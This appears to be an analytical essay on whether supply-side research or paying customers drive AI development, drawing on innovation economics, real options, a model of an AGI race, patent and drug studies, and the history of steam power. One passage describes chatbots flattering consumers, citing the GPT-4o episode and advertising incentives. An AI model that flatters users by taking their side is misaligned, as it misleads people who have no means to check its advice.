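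A programmer can bring an AI developer far more revenue than an ordinary user. Emberson and Sevilla cite reports that Apple lets some of its engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. An engineer who used the full amount on 230 working days would use $69,000 of tokens, as much as nearly 300 people pay in a year for a standard ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month. When chips are scarce, a developer that wants revenue will use them to serve programmers first.

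OpenAI's treatment of Sora, its video generator, fits this reasoning. Ojha says in *The Compute Crunch* that the company shelved Sora partly to free up compute, and that a product can now be impressive and popular but still lose out because it is too expensive to run. In other words, customers steer developers by how much they pay for each hour of chip time, not by popularity alone. Over the past year, OpenAI has also put more effort into business customers, after Anthropic showed how much they would spend. OpenAI's annualized revenue from these customers doubled in the third quarter of 2026.

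But developers had their own reasons to choose coding. A computer can check whether code works by running it, which makes programming unusually convenient for training. Coding agents also speed up the developers' own research, and on Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, this is central to Anthropic's plans. Customer demand and technical ambition were both reasons to build coding agents, so the agents' success can't show which mattered more. Sora is better evidence for the customer view, because OpenAI gave up something it had already built.

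### Free use, circular funding and timing

Some demand for AI would disappear if users had to pay the full cost. People use free chatbots for things they would never pay for, and Forrester says that AI use is still partly subsidised. A fixed subscription also encourages heavy use because extra requests cost the subscriber nothing, so some rationing may only show that the price is too low. This objection is weaker for Anthropic's business customers, most of whom pay for every token. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times the cost of serving its customers, so overall it was not selling below running cost.

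Some of the money also circulates between AI developers and their investors. For example, Amazon, as Cape Fear Advisors note, owns shares in Anthropic, which has committed to buying Amazon's computing power. Purchases like these are weak evidence of what final users want.

The most serious difficulty for this view is timing, because demand that appears after a product's release cannot have caused the release. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT's release was followed by hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars in revenue, and then by an investment boom in which Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. Customer demand can't explain ChatGPT's release, but it better explains what followed, because sales give developers a reason to build the next model and evidence of which uses make money.

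Developers still build far ahead of their orders. By June 2026, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of undelivered services. Kahn puts the company's commitments to buy or lease computing power at as much as $750 billion, about 70 times as much. Expected demand, rather than present demand, therefore justifies most of the spending. The gap doesn't mean that Anthropic will run out of customers, because the commitments run for many years and most customers pay as they go. Very fast sales growth gives some basis for expecting more demand, but Anthropic tells investors that it expects growth to slow.

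### What the customer view implies for safety

If paying customers drive the industry, they should be able to punish a developer whose products fail. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power regardless. Losing a tenth of its third-quarter revenue would have cost it $1.7 billion. OpenAI's customers had far less power over the company in 2022, when most of its money came from investors.

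Customers have already used this power when they disliked a model. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed OpenAI's flat revenue partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third quarter to users' dislike of several Claude models. Reliability is also a selling point. Ojha reports that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, criticised Anthropic in a leaked memo for restricting use and promised customers faster, more dependable service.

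However, reliability in that memo means that the service is available when a customer needs it. A service can be reliable and still help a criminal write malware. Businesses have good reason to avoid an agent that deletes their files, but much less reason to pay for tests that protect strangers. OpenAI also has some protection from customer pressure, because it reportedly holds $130 billion and expects to use up $45 billion in 2026. At that rate it could continue for nearly three years without raising more money.

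Customers may also reward speed. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model was taking market share within weeks of its release in late November. A developer that spends an extra month on safety tests could lose customers to a rival, and Anthropic says in its S-1 that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Chips are also scarce, so a company cannot sell the computing time it uses to look for dangerous behaviour. This suggests that strong demand makes safety testing more expensive.

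Flattery is likely to be a bigger problem with consumers than with businesses. A company that buys a coding agent soon finds out if the code doesn't run. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend has no similar way to check the advice, and may prefer an answer that takes their side, as many users did during the GPT-4o episode. InterCapital, an investment firm, says that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, while most of OpenAI's comes from consumers. OpenAI should therefore have a stronger incentive to flatter users, and its growing advertising business could strengthen that incentive if people who enjoy a conversation stay longer and see more advertisements.

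## The view that feedback and expected prizes drive AI

Anthropic's sales now cover the cost of its research computing, but its customers came because earlier research, which investors largely funded, had made the models useful. This history supports the supply view if the account starts with the research, and the customer view if it starts with the sales. One alternative is that better models and better uses for them cause each other. Another is that developers invest to win a future prize before a rival does, a motive that fits neither view.

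### The chain-linked account

Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model of innovation replaced the simplest picture, in which scientists make a discovery, engineers turn it into a product and a sales department finds buyers. The central chain in their model starts with a possible market and runs through a first design, detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and sale. Information also travels backwards. Testers report problems to designers, and users' experience can change the next product or the maker's idea of who might buy it.

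Research runs alongside the whole chain. Designers who meet a problem first look for an answer in existing knowledge, and turn to research only if they can't find one. Research sometimes leads directly to an invention, and new products such as scientific instruments help later research. A new product therefore comes into use only if somebody wants it and someone can solve the technical problems, which is why Kline and Rosenberg thought the argument over push and pull was artificial.

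ChatGPT's history fits the chain well, since it began with a complaint from GPT-3's users and the public then found uses OpenAI had not planned. But a diagram with arrows in both directions fits almost any history. It does not show how strong each connection is, which is largely what the supply and customer views disagree about.

### Better models and better uses

In *General Purpose Technologies*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) turned the idea of feedback into an economic model. One firm sells the general-purpose technology and chooses its quality, z. Each application sector buys it and chooses the level of its own technology, T. For a computer maker, z would include the speed of the processors it buys, and T the speed of the finished computer. For a hospital that uses AI, z might be a model's accuracy at reading scans, and T the quality of the records and working methods around it.

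An application sector chooses T to maximise its payoff minus its research costs:

payoff(price, z, T) − cost of reaching T

The central assumption is that a better general technology (a higher z) increases an application sector's payoff from improving its own technology further (raising T). For example, a hospital gains more from reorganising its records if the model that reads them is good. Application sectors therefore respond to a better model by investing more in their own technology. They then buy more of the general technology, which makes it more profitable for the seller to improve it again.

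A made-up example shows how the two sides interact:

z = 2 + 0.5T

T = 1 + 0.5z

The 2 is the quality the developer would reach without encouragement from application sectors, and the 1 is what those sectors would achieve without AI. The two 0.5s measure how strongly each side responds to the other. Putting the second equation into the first gives z = 2.5 + 0.25z, so z is 3.33 and T is 2.67. We can then add 1 to either constant and solve again.

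| Change | General quality, z | Application quality, T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| Developer's constant rises from 2 to 3 | 4.67 | 3.33 |
| Application sectors' constant rises from 1 to 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Both numbers rise whichever constant changes, so the fact that AI models and their uses improve together does not by itself show which improved first. In this example, the side that started the growth gains twice as much, but identifying that side from the gains requires knowing the two 0.5s and measuring both kinds of quality on the same scale, and there is no common scale for a model's skill and a hospital's working methods.

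Timing is a better clue, though it can mislead too. When the developer's constant rises by 1, z first rises by 1, then T rises by 0.5, then z by another 0.25, and so on in shrinking steps. Anyone who saw the first step would know the cause, but someone who started watching later would see only z and T rising in turn. Companies also act on forecasts, so expected orders may lead a developer to build a data centre before any orders arrive.

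The model applies to AI only if AI is a general-purpose technology. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey list six characteristics of such technologies in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. AI clearly has some of them, such as a wide range of uses and a role in producing its own successors, just as computers help engineers design the chips for later computers. It is less clear that AI has no close substitute, because people can still do much of the work it does. Bekar and colleagues also say that these technologies start out crude and become general-purpose gradually. In their view, the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but people can reasonably disagree about when that changed.

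### Too little investment or too much

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that if the seller and the application sectors deal with each other only through ordinary sales, both will innovate "too little, too late". One reason is that no single price gives both sides the right incentive. The seller has to charge more than its running costs to pay for research, but the application sectors would have the right incentive at a price equal to those costs, because a higher price reduces what they earn from their own inventions.

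Application sectors also benefit from each other's spending. If banks buy more AI, the developer can afford to build a better model, which hospitals can use as well. Banks have no reason to count the hospitals' gain when they set their budgets, so they buy less than would be best for everyone. Each cutback then leads to others, because application sectors buy less when the model is worse, and the developer invests less when sales fall. Contracts to develop technology jointly can reduce the problem. A large early buyer that is willing to share the risk can also help, as the US Defense Department did for microelectronics.

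Poor forecasts add to the delay. A hospital that expects a much better AI model next year may put off the new records system that would make this year's model useful. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how firms adopt AI while the technology is improving quickly, and the approach in its title would be sensible for the hospital.

All of this seems to conflict with the common complaint that companies are investing far too much in AI. The investment bank Jefferies thinks the most likely result of the boom is massive destruction of American capital (Shontell, 2026, *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*). Even Sam Altman said in September 2026 that new data-centre companies were promising huge amounts of compute without the revenue or buyers to support it (Kiplinger, *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*).

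Both complaints can be right, because investors can lose money on something that benefits society. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, earns its owner $80 million and gives customers $50 million of benefit beyond what they pay. Investors lose $20 million, but society as a whole gains $30 million. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said that investors as a group lost money in the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, but that the boom produced a couple of life-saving drugs.

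However, the case for "too little" is weaker for AI than for the technology in the model. The model has only one seller, so rivals never duplicate each other's work. If two developers each spent $100 million to provide the same $130 million of total benefit, society would lose $70 million. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also assume that anything that raises an application sector's payoff raises social welfare correspondingly. Under that assumption, an AI tool that was profitable for its users but dangerous to everyone else would count as a pure gain.

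The world may well have too many chips and too few hospitals that know how to use them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar point in January 2026. He said that a telltale sign of a bubble would be people talking only about technology companies, which would be "purely supply-side". His example of a wider benefit was a successful drug that had reached the market because AI sped up its clinical trial.

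### Why uncertainty favours waiting

Investors who don't know how large the AI market will be would normally have a reason to delay. A company that can wait may learn something that saves it from a bad investment. Economists call the opportunity to invest later a real option. The economists Mason and Weeds note that the usual rule, to invest whenever the expected return exceeds the cost, is generally incorrect because it leaves out the option to wait.

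Pindyck (2008), in *Lectures on Real Options*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, $1 now and every year afterwards is worth $11 today, so the two choices are worth:

build now = 11 × 100 − 800 = $300

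wait, and build only if the price rises = 0.5 × (11 × 150 − 800) ÷ 1.1 = $386

Building now is profitable, but waiting is worth $86 more because the company can choose not to build if the widget price falls to $50. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the price could move to $175 or $25 instead, waiting would be worth $511, while building now would still be worth $300.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival will build during the year and take the whole market. Waiting is then worth 70% of $386, or $270, which is less than building now is worth, so the company should build now. The two choices are worth the same when the chance is about 22%, or about 41% with the wider range of prices. Uncertainty therefore still favours waiting, but a high enough chance of losing the market to a rival outweighs it.

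Competition does not always cause a rush. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms that could each invest in research for the same patent. In one outcome, the fear that a rival will invest first makes waiting less valuable, and one firm invests before the other. In another, both firms wait longer than a firm with no competitor would, because neither wants to start a race.

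### Tan's model of a race to AGI

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this reasoning to two states competing to deploy AGI. The leader, which deploys first, pays a cost I. The system is safe with probability π, in which case it produces value V, and the follower gets a share S while the leader gets the rest. If the system is unsafe, a catastrophe causes each state a loss of D.

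leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. As long as the follower's share is below half, leading is better once V exceeds this threshold, which does not include D:

I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

The catastrophe does affect whether the leader can expect to gain at all. For that, V must exceed a second threshold:

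(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing. Leading is then better than following if V exceeds 12.5, but the leader expects a net gain only if V exceeds 37.5. If V is 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20, so each state would rather lead. Doubling D raises those losses to 30 and 40, but leading is still better by 10. The two states would expect a combined gain only if V exceeded 62.5, because a catastrophe would hurt both of them.

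When V is 25, the outcome is better if neither state deploys, because neither loses anything. The argument for deploying therefore depends on each state believing that the other will deploy anyway. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, and contrasts it with Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who study the choice between racing and cooperating before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the first-mover advantage.

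*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the others will give up first.

In Tan's model, a state that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to lead. The advantage of leading grows by D, the harm from a catastrophe, multiplied by the difference it sees between the two systems' probabilities of being safe. If D is 100, a state that thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70% gains another 10 from leading. For such a state, a worse potential catastrophe makes racing more attractive. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

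Sharing the prize would have the opposite effect. If the follower were guaranteed 40% of the value in the example above, leading would not beat following until V reached 62.5, which is also when the two states together start to gain. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to share the profits of AGI. Another proposal is to make the leader put up collateral, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Full deterrence would require collateral of twice D, which Tan admits would be impossible if D is the cost of global ruin.

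The model comes from real options theory, but neither of its thresholds includes uncertainty about V. It shows why a shared danger might fail to stop a race, but not how strong a rival's threat must be to outweigh the value of learning more. It also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing, which is not true of AI companies today. Anthropic has often released models just after a rival, and its sales have still grown quickly. The argument applies to developers only if some future prize is much harder to share than the present market, and it is uncertain whether AGI would be such a prize.

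### What executives say about underinvesting

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, has said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". His stated reason was that Alphabet could find other uses for the infrastructure, which would last a long time. That is a reason to invest early even without competitors. In the factory example, a company that could resell its factory for more than about $740 after a fall in the price would do better to build immediately.

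Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, gave another reason in October 2026. "By the time you need it, it's too late," she said of investment (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Data centres take a long time to build, so even a monopolist would have to start before its customers needed the capacity.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to the argument about pre-emption in December 2025. Kiplinger quotes him as saying that companies risk underreacting or overextending when they don't know when the economic value will arrive. He added that competition between companies, and with authoritarian states, creates "a lot of pressure to push things".

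Executives have to justify their spending to shareholders, so these remarks are weak evidence of what drives the spending. The founding of OpenAI is a better example of the fear of losing a prize, because its founders were worried about Google before they had any sales to protect.

### What would refute this view

The feedback argument would fail if either side did not respond to the other. If customers' spending did not affect developers' research, the first 0.5 in the worked example would be zero and the supply view would be right. If application sectors did not invest more when models improved, the second 0.5 would be zero and the customer view would be closer to the truth.

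Researchers could test this with an event that directly changed only AI models or only their applications. A law that made hospitals digitise their records would raise application quality without improving any AI model. If developers then put more research into medical AI, that would be evidence that they respond to customers. An unexpected advance in training methods would allow the reverse test, of whether customers respond to better models. Slow productivity growth would not refute the feedback argument because, as Bekar and colleagues explain, newer theories of general-purpose technologies do not predict any particular slowdown or surge in the wider economy.

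The prize argument implies that developers would slow down if they knew their rivals had done so. If one developer carried on at full speed after every rival had verifiably stopped, its main motive would have to be something other than the prize, such as present customers or its own technical ambitions. Spending should also fall if it becomes clear that the second company to build AGI would still get a large share of the rewards.

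These tests are hard to run while the prize stays vague. Anthropic's computing commitments far exceed its customers' signed contracts, which is consistent with both a race for AGI and a forecast of ordinary sales growth. Chidamber and Kon's complaint about demand pull applies here too, because an investor can always imagine a prize large enough to justify any amount of spending. For the argument to be testable, its supporters would need to say in advance how large the prize is, when they expect someone to win it and how much the runner-up would get.

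## What innovation studies found about push and pull

Economists have tested push and pull in older industries by checking whether inventions follow markets or the reverse. Their results disagree, partly because invention and demand are hard to measure and each study measured them differently.

### Patents and investment

Schmookler, whose work made demand pull influential, assumed that many people can invent and that they work on whatever problems pay. A larger market should therefore attract more inventors. To test this, he counted American patents for capital goods, the equipment that companies use in production, and sorted them by the industry that would use the equipment. He compared the counts with each industry's investment. His sample covered up to 23 industries, including railways, glass and sugar, at several dates between 1936 and 1950.

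In *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, Scherer (1982) reports that differences in investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the differences in patents between industries. An industry that invested twice as much got about twice as many patents.

Schmookler also sorted a different set of patents by the industry that produced the invention, and compared the counts with each industry's sales. Sales accounted for only about 43% of the differences in patenting between industries. He thought this was because industries such as chemicals and electronics had more science to draw on, and so produced more inventions for each dollar of sales. Those inventions still went to the industries that were spending the most, so on this account demand affected what was invented, while science affected which industries invented it.

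Scherer retested these findings because Schmookler's industries were few and mostly old, and his equipment patents made up only 6% to 8% of the American total. The new sample contained 15,112 patents that 443 large corporations received over ten months in 1976 and 1977. Four students read the patents and recorded which of 245 manufacturing industries had produced each invention and which would use it.

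| What Scherer compared with patents | Share of the differences in patents it explained |
|---|---|
| Investment by the industries that would use new equipment | 54% |
| Purchases by the industries that would use new materials | 15% |
| Sales of the industries that produced the inventions | 24% |
| The same sales, with a separate rate for each type of technology | 81% |

Investment still predicted equipment patents, but less closely than in Schmookler's sample. An industry that invested twice as much got only about 60% more patents. The fit improved to 65% when Scherer left out car assembly, car parts and steel, which invested heavily but attracted few inventions. Demand was much more weakly related to new materials.

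The last two rows show how much technology matters. Before looking at any results, Scherer sorted the inventing industries into seven groups by how much useful knowledge they could draw on. Giving each group its own rate of patents per dollar of sales raised the explained share from 24% to 81%. An extra dollar of sales in electronics came with about eight times as many patents as an extra dollar in mechanical industries, though some of that gap may come from different patenting habits. Scherer concluded that any adequate account of technological change must include both demand and technical opportunity.

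These comparisons between industries can't show what caused what. An industry may invest heavily because somebody has just invented a better machine for it. Scherer also found that patents matched investment best in roughly the year when the inventors were at work, with no delay between demand and invention. That could be chance, or companies may have started inventing before the demand fully arrived.

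Mowery and Rosenberg directed their 1979 critique mainly at studies of individual firms, whose conclusions that market demand was the dominant influence on innovation were widely quoted in debates about government policy. They objected that these studies confused demand with any kind of need. That objection applies less to Schmookler and Scherer, who measured what industries spent. But investment also rises when equipment gets cheaper or better, so neither showed that a demand curve had shifted.

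### Wind turbines, Swedish products and American factories

Governments created much of the early demand for wind power, which makes it a useful test of demand pull. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, Nemet (2009) measured important inventions by looking at patents that many later patents cite. Inventors filed far fewer of these patents just as government policies were turning wind power into a multi-billion-dollar market. If demand drove important inventions, the number should have gone up.

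Nemet gives three explanations. The industry quickly settled on one design, which left less of a market for anything radically different. Nobody knew how long the policies would last, so inventions that needed several years to pay off looked risky. Research funding and presidential interest in energy were also falling.

The second explanation is compatible with demand pull, because a subsidy that may end next year creates present demand but very little expected demand, and an invention that takes a long time to develop depends on expected demand. The third explanation favours push. Wind power therefore shows that a big market isn't enough to produce important inventions, but not that demand has no effect on them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Unlocking Clean Energy* explains that help for buyers can even hold back newer technologies, because mature ones expand faster in response and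 can crowd them out, especially where the market has a fixed size.

Taalbi (2017), in *What drives innovation?*, searched 15 trade journals, rather than patents, for significant new products that Swedish companies launched between 1970 and 2007. Taalbi used the articles to classify what had led to each of 3,377 innovations.

| Origin of the innovation | 1970–1989 | 1990–2007 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
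| A problem, such as high energy prices or pollution | 47% | 42% | 45% |
| A new technical opportunity | 40% | 42% | 41% |
| A market opening or a customer's requirement | 12% | 16% | 14% |
| Routine search for better performance | 15% | 12% | 14% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some innovations had more than one origin.

The figure for market openings is low partly because of how Taalbi defined them. If an innovation solved a problem for one firm and gave another firm something to sell, it counted as a response to a problem. In 1974, for example, Sweden ran short of wood, and companies developed machinery to get more wood from each tree. The makers of those machines would surely have said they were meeting demand. Other problems came from the law. Saab-Scania and Volvo each developed catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, while the United States was tightening its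 rules on car exhaust.

The results for computing are better evidence of push. Compared with products from low-technology industries, new computers and software were much more likely to come from technical opportunities, and computers were less likely to respond to a market opening. Many of the opportunities came from microelectronics. In 1973, for example, the Swedish engineering company ASEA launched the first commercially available all-electric robot with a microprocessor.

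The clearest statistical support for push comes from Hötte, who studied 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. Hötte linked the industries by the goods they bought from each other and by the patents they cited. The data come at five-year intervals, so Hötte could see which changes came first. Under push, an industry should grow after the industries whose patents it cites have produced more inventions. Under pull, an industry should patent more after its own or its customers' sales have grown.

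Hötte's results supported push. When an industry's main sources of knowledge had 1% more patents, its output was about 2.6% larger five years later, although this measure varied too little for the exact size to mean much. Growth in sales had no detectable effect on later patents across the whole sample. Hötte found weak signs of pull alongside push only in the industries that patent most. The evidence for push was much stronger after 2000, which Hötte attributes largely to the growth of electronics and computing.

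Semiconductors, for example, ranked third among all industries by patents in 1977–1982 but did not reach the top ten by output until 1997–2002. By 2007–2012 they were first. However, Hötte adjusts output for changes in price. If chips become cheaper and customers keep spending the same amount, measured output rises, so part of the growth in output reflects technical progress.

There are other reasons for caution. The Sargan test, a standard check on the method, gives p-values below 0.01 in all the main versions of the analysis, which normally means that the data conflict with an assumption needed to separate cause from effect. Hötte also cites Geroski and Walters (1995), who followed manufacturing through the business cycle and found that output affected innovation but not the reverse.

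### Larger markets for drugs and vaccines

A better test needs a market that grows for reasons unrelated to science. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, found one in the ageing of the American population. As the baby boomers grew older, the market expanded for drugs that middle-aged people take and shrank for drugs that young people take. They estimated the size of each market from the number and income of people in each age group. They assumed that each age group's drug use stayed the same over time, so that a successful new drug could not enlarge its own estimated market. They then compared the estimates with the drugs that American regulators had approved.

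Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% increase in the potential market for drugs led to about 4% more new drugs, excluding copies of existing ones. It also led to between 4% and 6% more drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States. The number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual sales, which also rose by about 4% when the potential market grew by 1%. This makes the effects more plausible than they first look. The results generally held up after accounting for advances in biotechnology.

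Their theoretical model includes push as well as pull. It can be written like this:

new drugs per year = yearly profit from the leading drug ÷ research cost of a new drug − interest rate

Suppose the leading drug for a disease earns $100 million a year, a better one costs $400 million of research on average, and the interest rate is 5%. Companies will produce 0.2 new drugs a year, or one every five years. The rate rises to 0.45 if the number of patients doubles, and also if a scientific advance halves the cost of research, so someone who saw only the number of new drugs could not tell which had happened. If the leading drug earned only $20 million a year, nobody would do the research.

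The study also shows how expected demand can look like push. A drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, yet approvals of new ingredients matched the size of the market at the time of approval or five years later. Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies were responding to forecasts of the market 10 to 20 years ahead, which is feasible because it is easy to predict how many 60-year-olds there will be. In data like Hötte's, such research would come before the growth in sales and so count as push.

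Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. Finkelstein compared vaccines for the six diseases these policies affected with vaccines for other diseases. The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials. Each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led to roughly 6 cents of extra yearly investment.

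The 1986 fund is a doubtful example of demand pull because it mainly reduced the sellers' legal costs. The other two policies did add buyers, and trials increased after both.

Finkelstein found no increase in animal tests or patents, which come earlier in the process. The extra trials began about a year after each policy, too soon for companies to have started from basic research. *Health Policy and Technological Change*, a working-paper version of the study, describes this last stage as turning existing technology into products. But the data on animal tests were poor, and vaccine researchers patent relatively little of their basic work, so the study could have missed a response at the earlier stages.

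Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins focused on early research in *Market Size and Research: Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*. They studied Medicare Part D, which changed the size of drug markets by adding insurance for prescription drugs. They found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the decade that followed.

More recent evidence of pull comes from China. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) found that drug companies did more research after a policy change gave them reason to expect insurance coverage. The effect on clinical trials was larger among Chinese companies, which sell mainly in China, and their trials were more likely to involve drugs that were new to the world.

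### Radical steps and later refinements

These findings can be reconciled if push matters more for radical inventions and demand guides their later refinement. Hötte cites a 1984 study by Walsh that found this sequence in the chemical industry. Breakthroughs created new markets, and the growth of those markets then led companies to make smaller improvements.

One reason to expect this is Geroski's point that buyers can't ask for a product they can't yet imagine. Another is that before the necessary science exists, research on a new product costs so much, or is so unlikely to succeed, that no realistic market would justify it. Once a first version works, companies know roughly what an improvement will cost.

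Several of the studies fit this pattern. In Taalbi's data, products new to the world were more likely than others to come from technical opportunities or problems, and less likely to come from market openings. Inventors filed fewer important wind patents as the market grew. The vaccine policies increased the number of late-stage trials but had no visible effect on early research.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* adds some indirect support from electronic components. M'Hamdi and Jeong used 1.74 million product records to track the best available performance on measures such as memory speed. In the 29 capabilities they studied closely, 78% of the periods of large improvement lasted a single year. When they tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities, adding information about the products on sale and the number of competitors did not improve on forecasts based on past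 advances alone. If customers steered these advances, one might expect information about the products on sale to help predict them. But the records contain no sales figures, so this is a weak test of demand.

The drug results are the main exception. Acemoglu and Linn treat drugs with new active ingredients as the more radical ones, and these responded to market size at least as strongly as other new drugs did. But a new ingredient may closely resemble an older one, which would make the drug less radical than it sounds. The studies also use "radical" to mean different things, including a frequently cited patent, a product new to the world and an early stage of research. It is therefore reasonable to expect the pattern in a new technology, but the pattern is too uncertain to settle a particular case.

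AI's recent history fits this pattern fairly well. OpenAI built ChatGPT with little idea of how people would use it, while developers improved coding agents after customers had shown how much they would pay. If the pattern continues, customers will have more influence over faults in products they already use, such as a coding agent that deletes files, than over whether a developer tries a new training method whose dangers nobody yet understands. This is an inference from other industries, and none of the studies above tested it on AI.

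### How far the evidence applies to AI

Patents are a poor measure of progress in frontier AI. OpenAI and DeepMind published their scaling laws as papers, and a company can keep a training method secret instead of patenting it. Even in older industries, the number of patents depends heavily on the kind of work a company does. Scherer found that car makers spent $3.55 million on research for each patent, six times the average, because much of their research was styling and testing. Hötte notes that patents capture radical inventions better than they capture how technology spreads and is used. Studies based on patents may therefore miss many of the small improvements that customers ask for, which would make push look stronger than it is.

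Recent work has counted AI patents, but not to test whether push or pull drives invention. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) found that a small group of large private companies dominates AI patenting in the United States, while Chinese AI patents come from a wider mix of companies, universities and state-owned enterprises. In both countries, markets value AI patents more highly than other patents. This is a sign of expected demand, though it doesn't show that the expectation caused the inventions.

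*The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) found that long-run trends in patenting changed mostly after 2010. In China, patents for core AI and for robots that use AI have moved together over the long run, but in the United States the link is weak among the organisations that apply for patents. Neither result shows whether push or pull drove the patenting.

*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) comes closer to a test of push. It compared companies' AI patents with earlier ones from research institutions and from individuals. Companies tended to patent more in areas where research institutions had recently patented. Earlier patents by individuals had no such positive relation, so the result probably doesn't just reflect a general rise in AI patenting. The pattern suggests that knowledge moved from research institutions to companies,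 but both could also have been responding to the same expected market, with research institutions responding first.

Hötte's manufacturing data cover semiconductors and computers but not software, and they end in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT. They are more useful for understanding chipmakers such as Nvidia than for understanding OpenAI or Anthropic.

The biggest difficulty with these tests is that they depend on matching each invention to a particular market. Scherer had to leave out 34% of the patents because their uses were too broad to assign to any set of industries. A general-purpose AI model would probably have been left out too. The evidence that inventions follow investment therefore comes from equipment with a few known users, such as a machine for making glass.

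The drug studies have the same limitation. As the population ages, a drug company can move researchers from acne to arthritis, and the change will show up in new approvals. But a frontier developer trains one model that both dermatologists and programmers use, so a rise in demand from either group may just increase its budget for the next general model. Researchers could apply Acemoglu and Linn's method to specialised AI products, such as by checking whether an ageing population leads to more AI tools for reading scans. That would test whether demand steers the application sectors, but it would reveal much less about what drives the underlying models.

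## What earlier general-purpose technologies show

Statistical tests work poorly on technologies with many uses, but history can show who first paid for such a technology and whom it later harmed. Steam, railways, electricity and computing are common comparisons for AI. Nuclear power has too few uses to be a general-purpose technology, but it is a clear case of suppliers pushing a product on buyers who had not asked for it.

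### Steam power in mines and factories

As British mines went deeper, they flooded. Thomas Savery sold the first workable steam pump, and in the 1710s Thomas Newcomen introduced an engine that could drain much deeper mines. By 1733 about a hundred Newcomen engines had been built, mostly for mines, even though the patent's owners charged up to £350 a year for the right to use one. Mine owners bought the engines for mines that were already flooding, so engine capacity was not built before there was a use for it.

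Demand pull explains why people wanted a better pump for drainage, but not why they got a steam engine. The Economic History Society's *British engineering skills in the age of steam* explains that mining districts in Germany and around Liège had already solved the problem with a different technology. Britain had failed to copy that technology and had to look for an alternative.

James Watt later made the engine much more economical. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, describes what happened next in a paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have produced more power at lower cost, but Watt considered the risk of explosion unacceptable. Their patent kept competitors away until 1800. Soon afterwards, Richard Trevithick in England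 and Oliver Evans in the United States introduced high-pressure engines.

Customers wanted more power, and other engineers, many of them poorly trained, were willing to take the risk Watt had refused. In this case, demand made the technology more dangerous. Watt's warnings also protected his business, and Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt spread exaggerated reports of an explosion.

Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes the effect on factories. Workers put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure. An inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers below four storeys of workers. Recorded deaths from boiler explosions rose from 209 in the 1840s to 710 in the 1860s. Better records and wider use of steam explain part of the increase, but deaths grew faster than the total power of the engines.

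Parliament regulated boilers on trains in 1840 and on passenger steamships in 1851, but not in factories. After a fatal explosion, a coroner's jury usually returned a verdict of accidental death, often without hearing from an engineer. Manufacturers set up a private inspection association in Manchester in 1855, partly to remove any excuse for government inspection. A parliamentary committee considered the problem in 1870 and 1871, but its chairman also sat on the association's committee and four of its members owned cotton-spinning businesses. It rejected compulsory inspection because it feared that inspection would make owners feel less responsible for safety.

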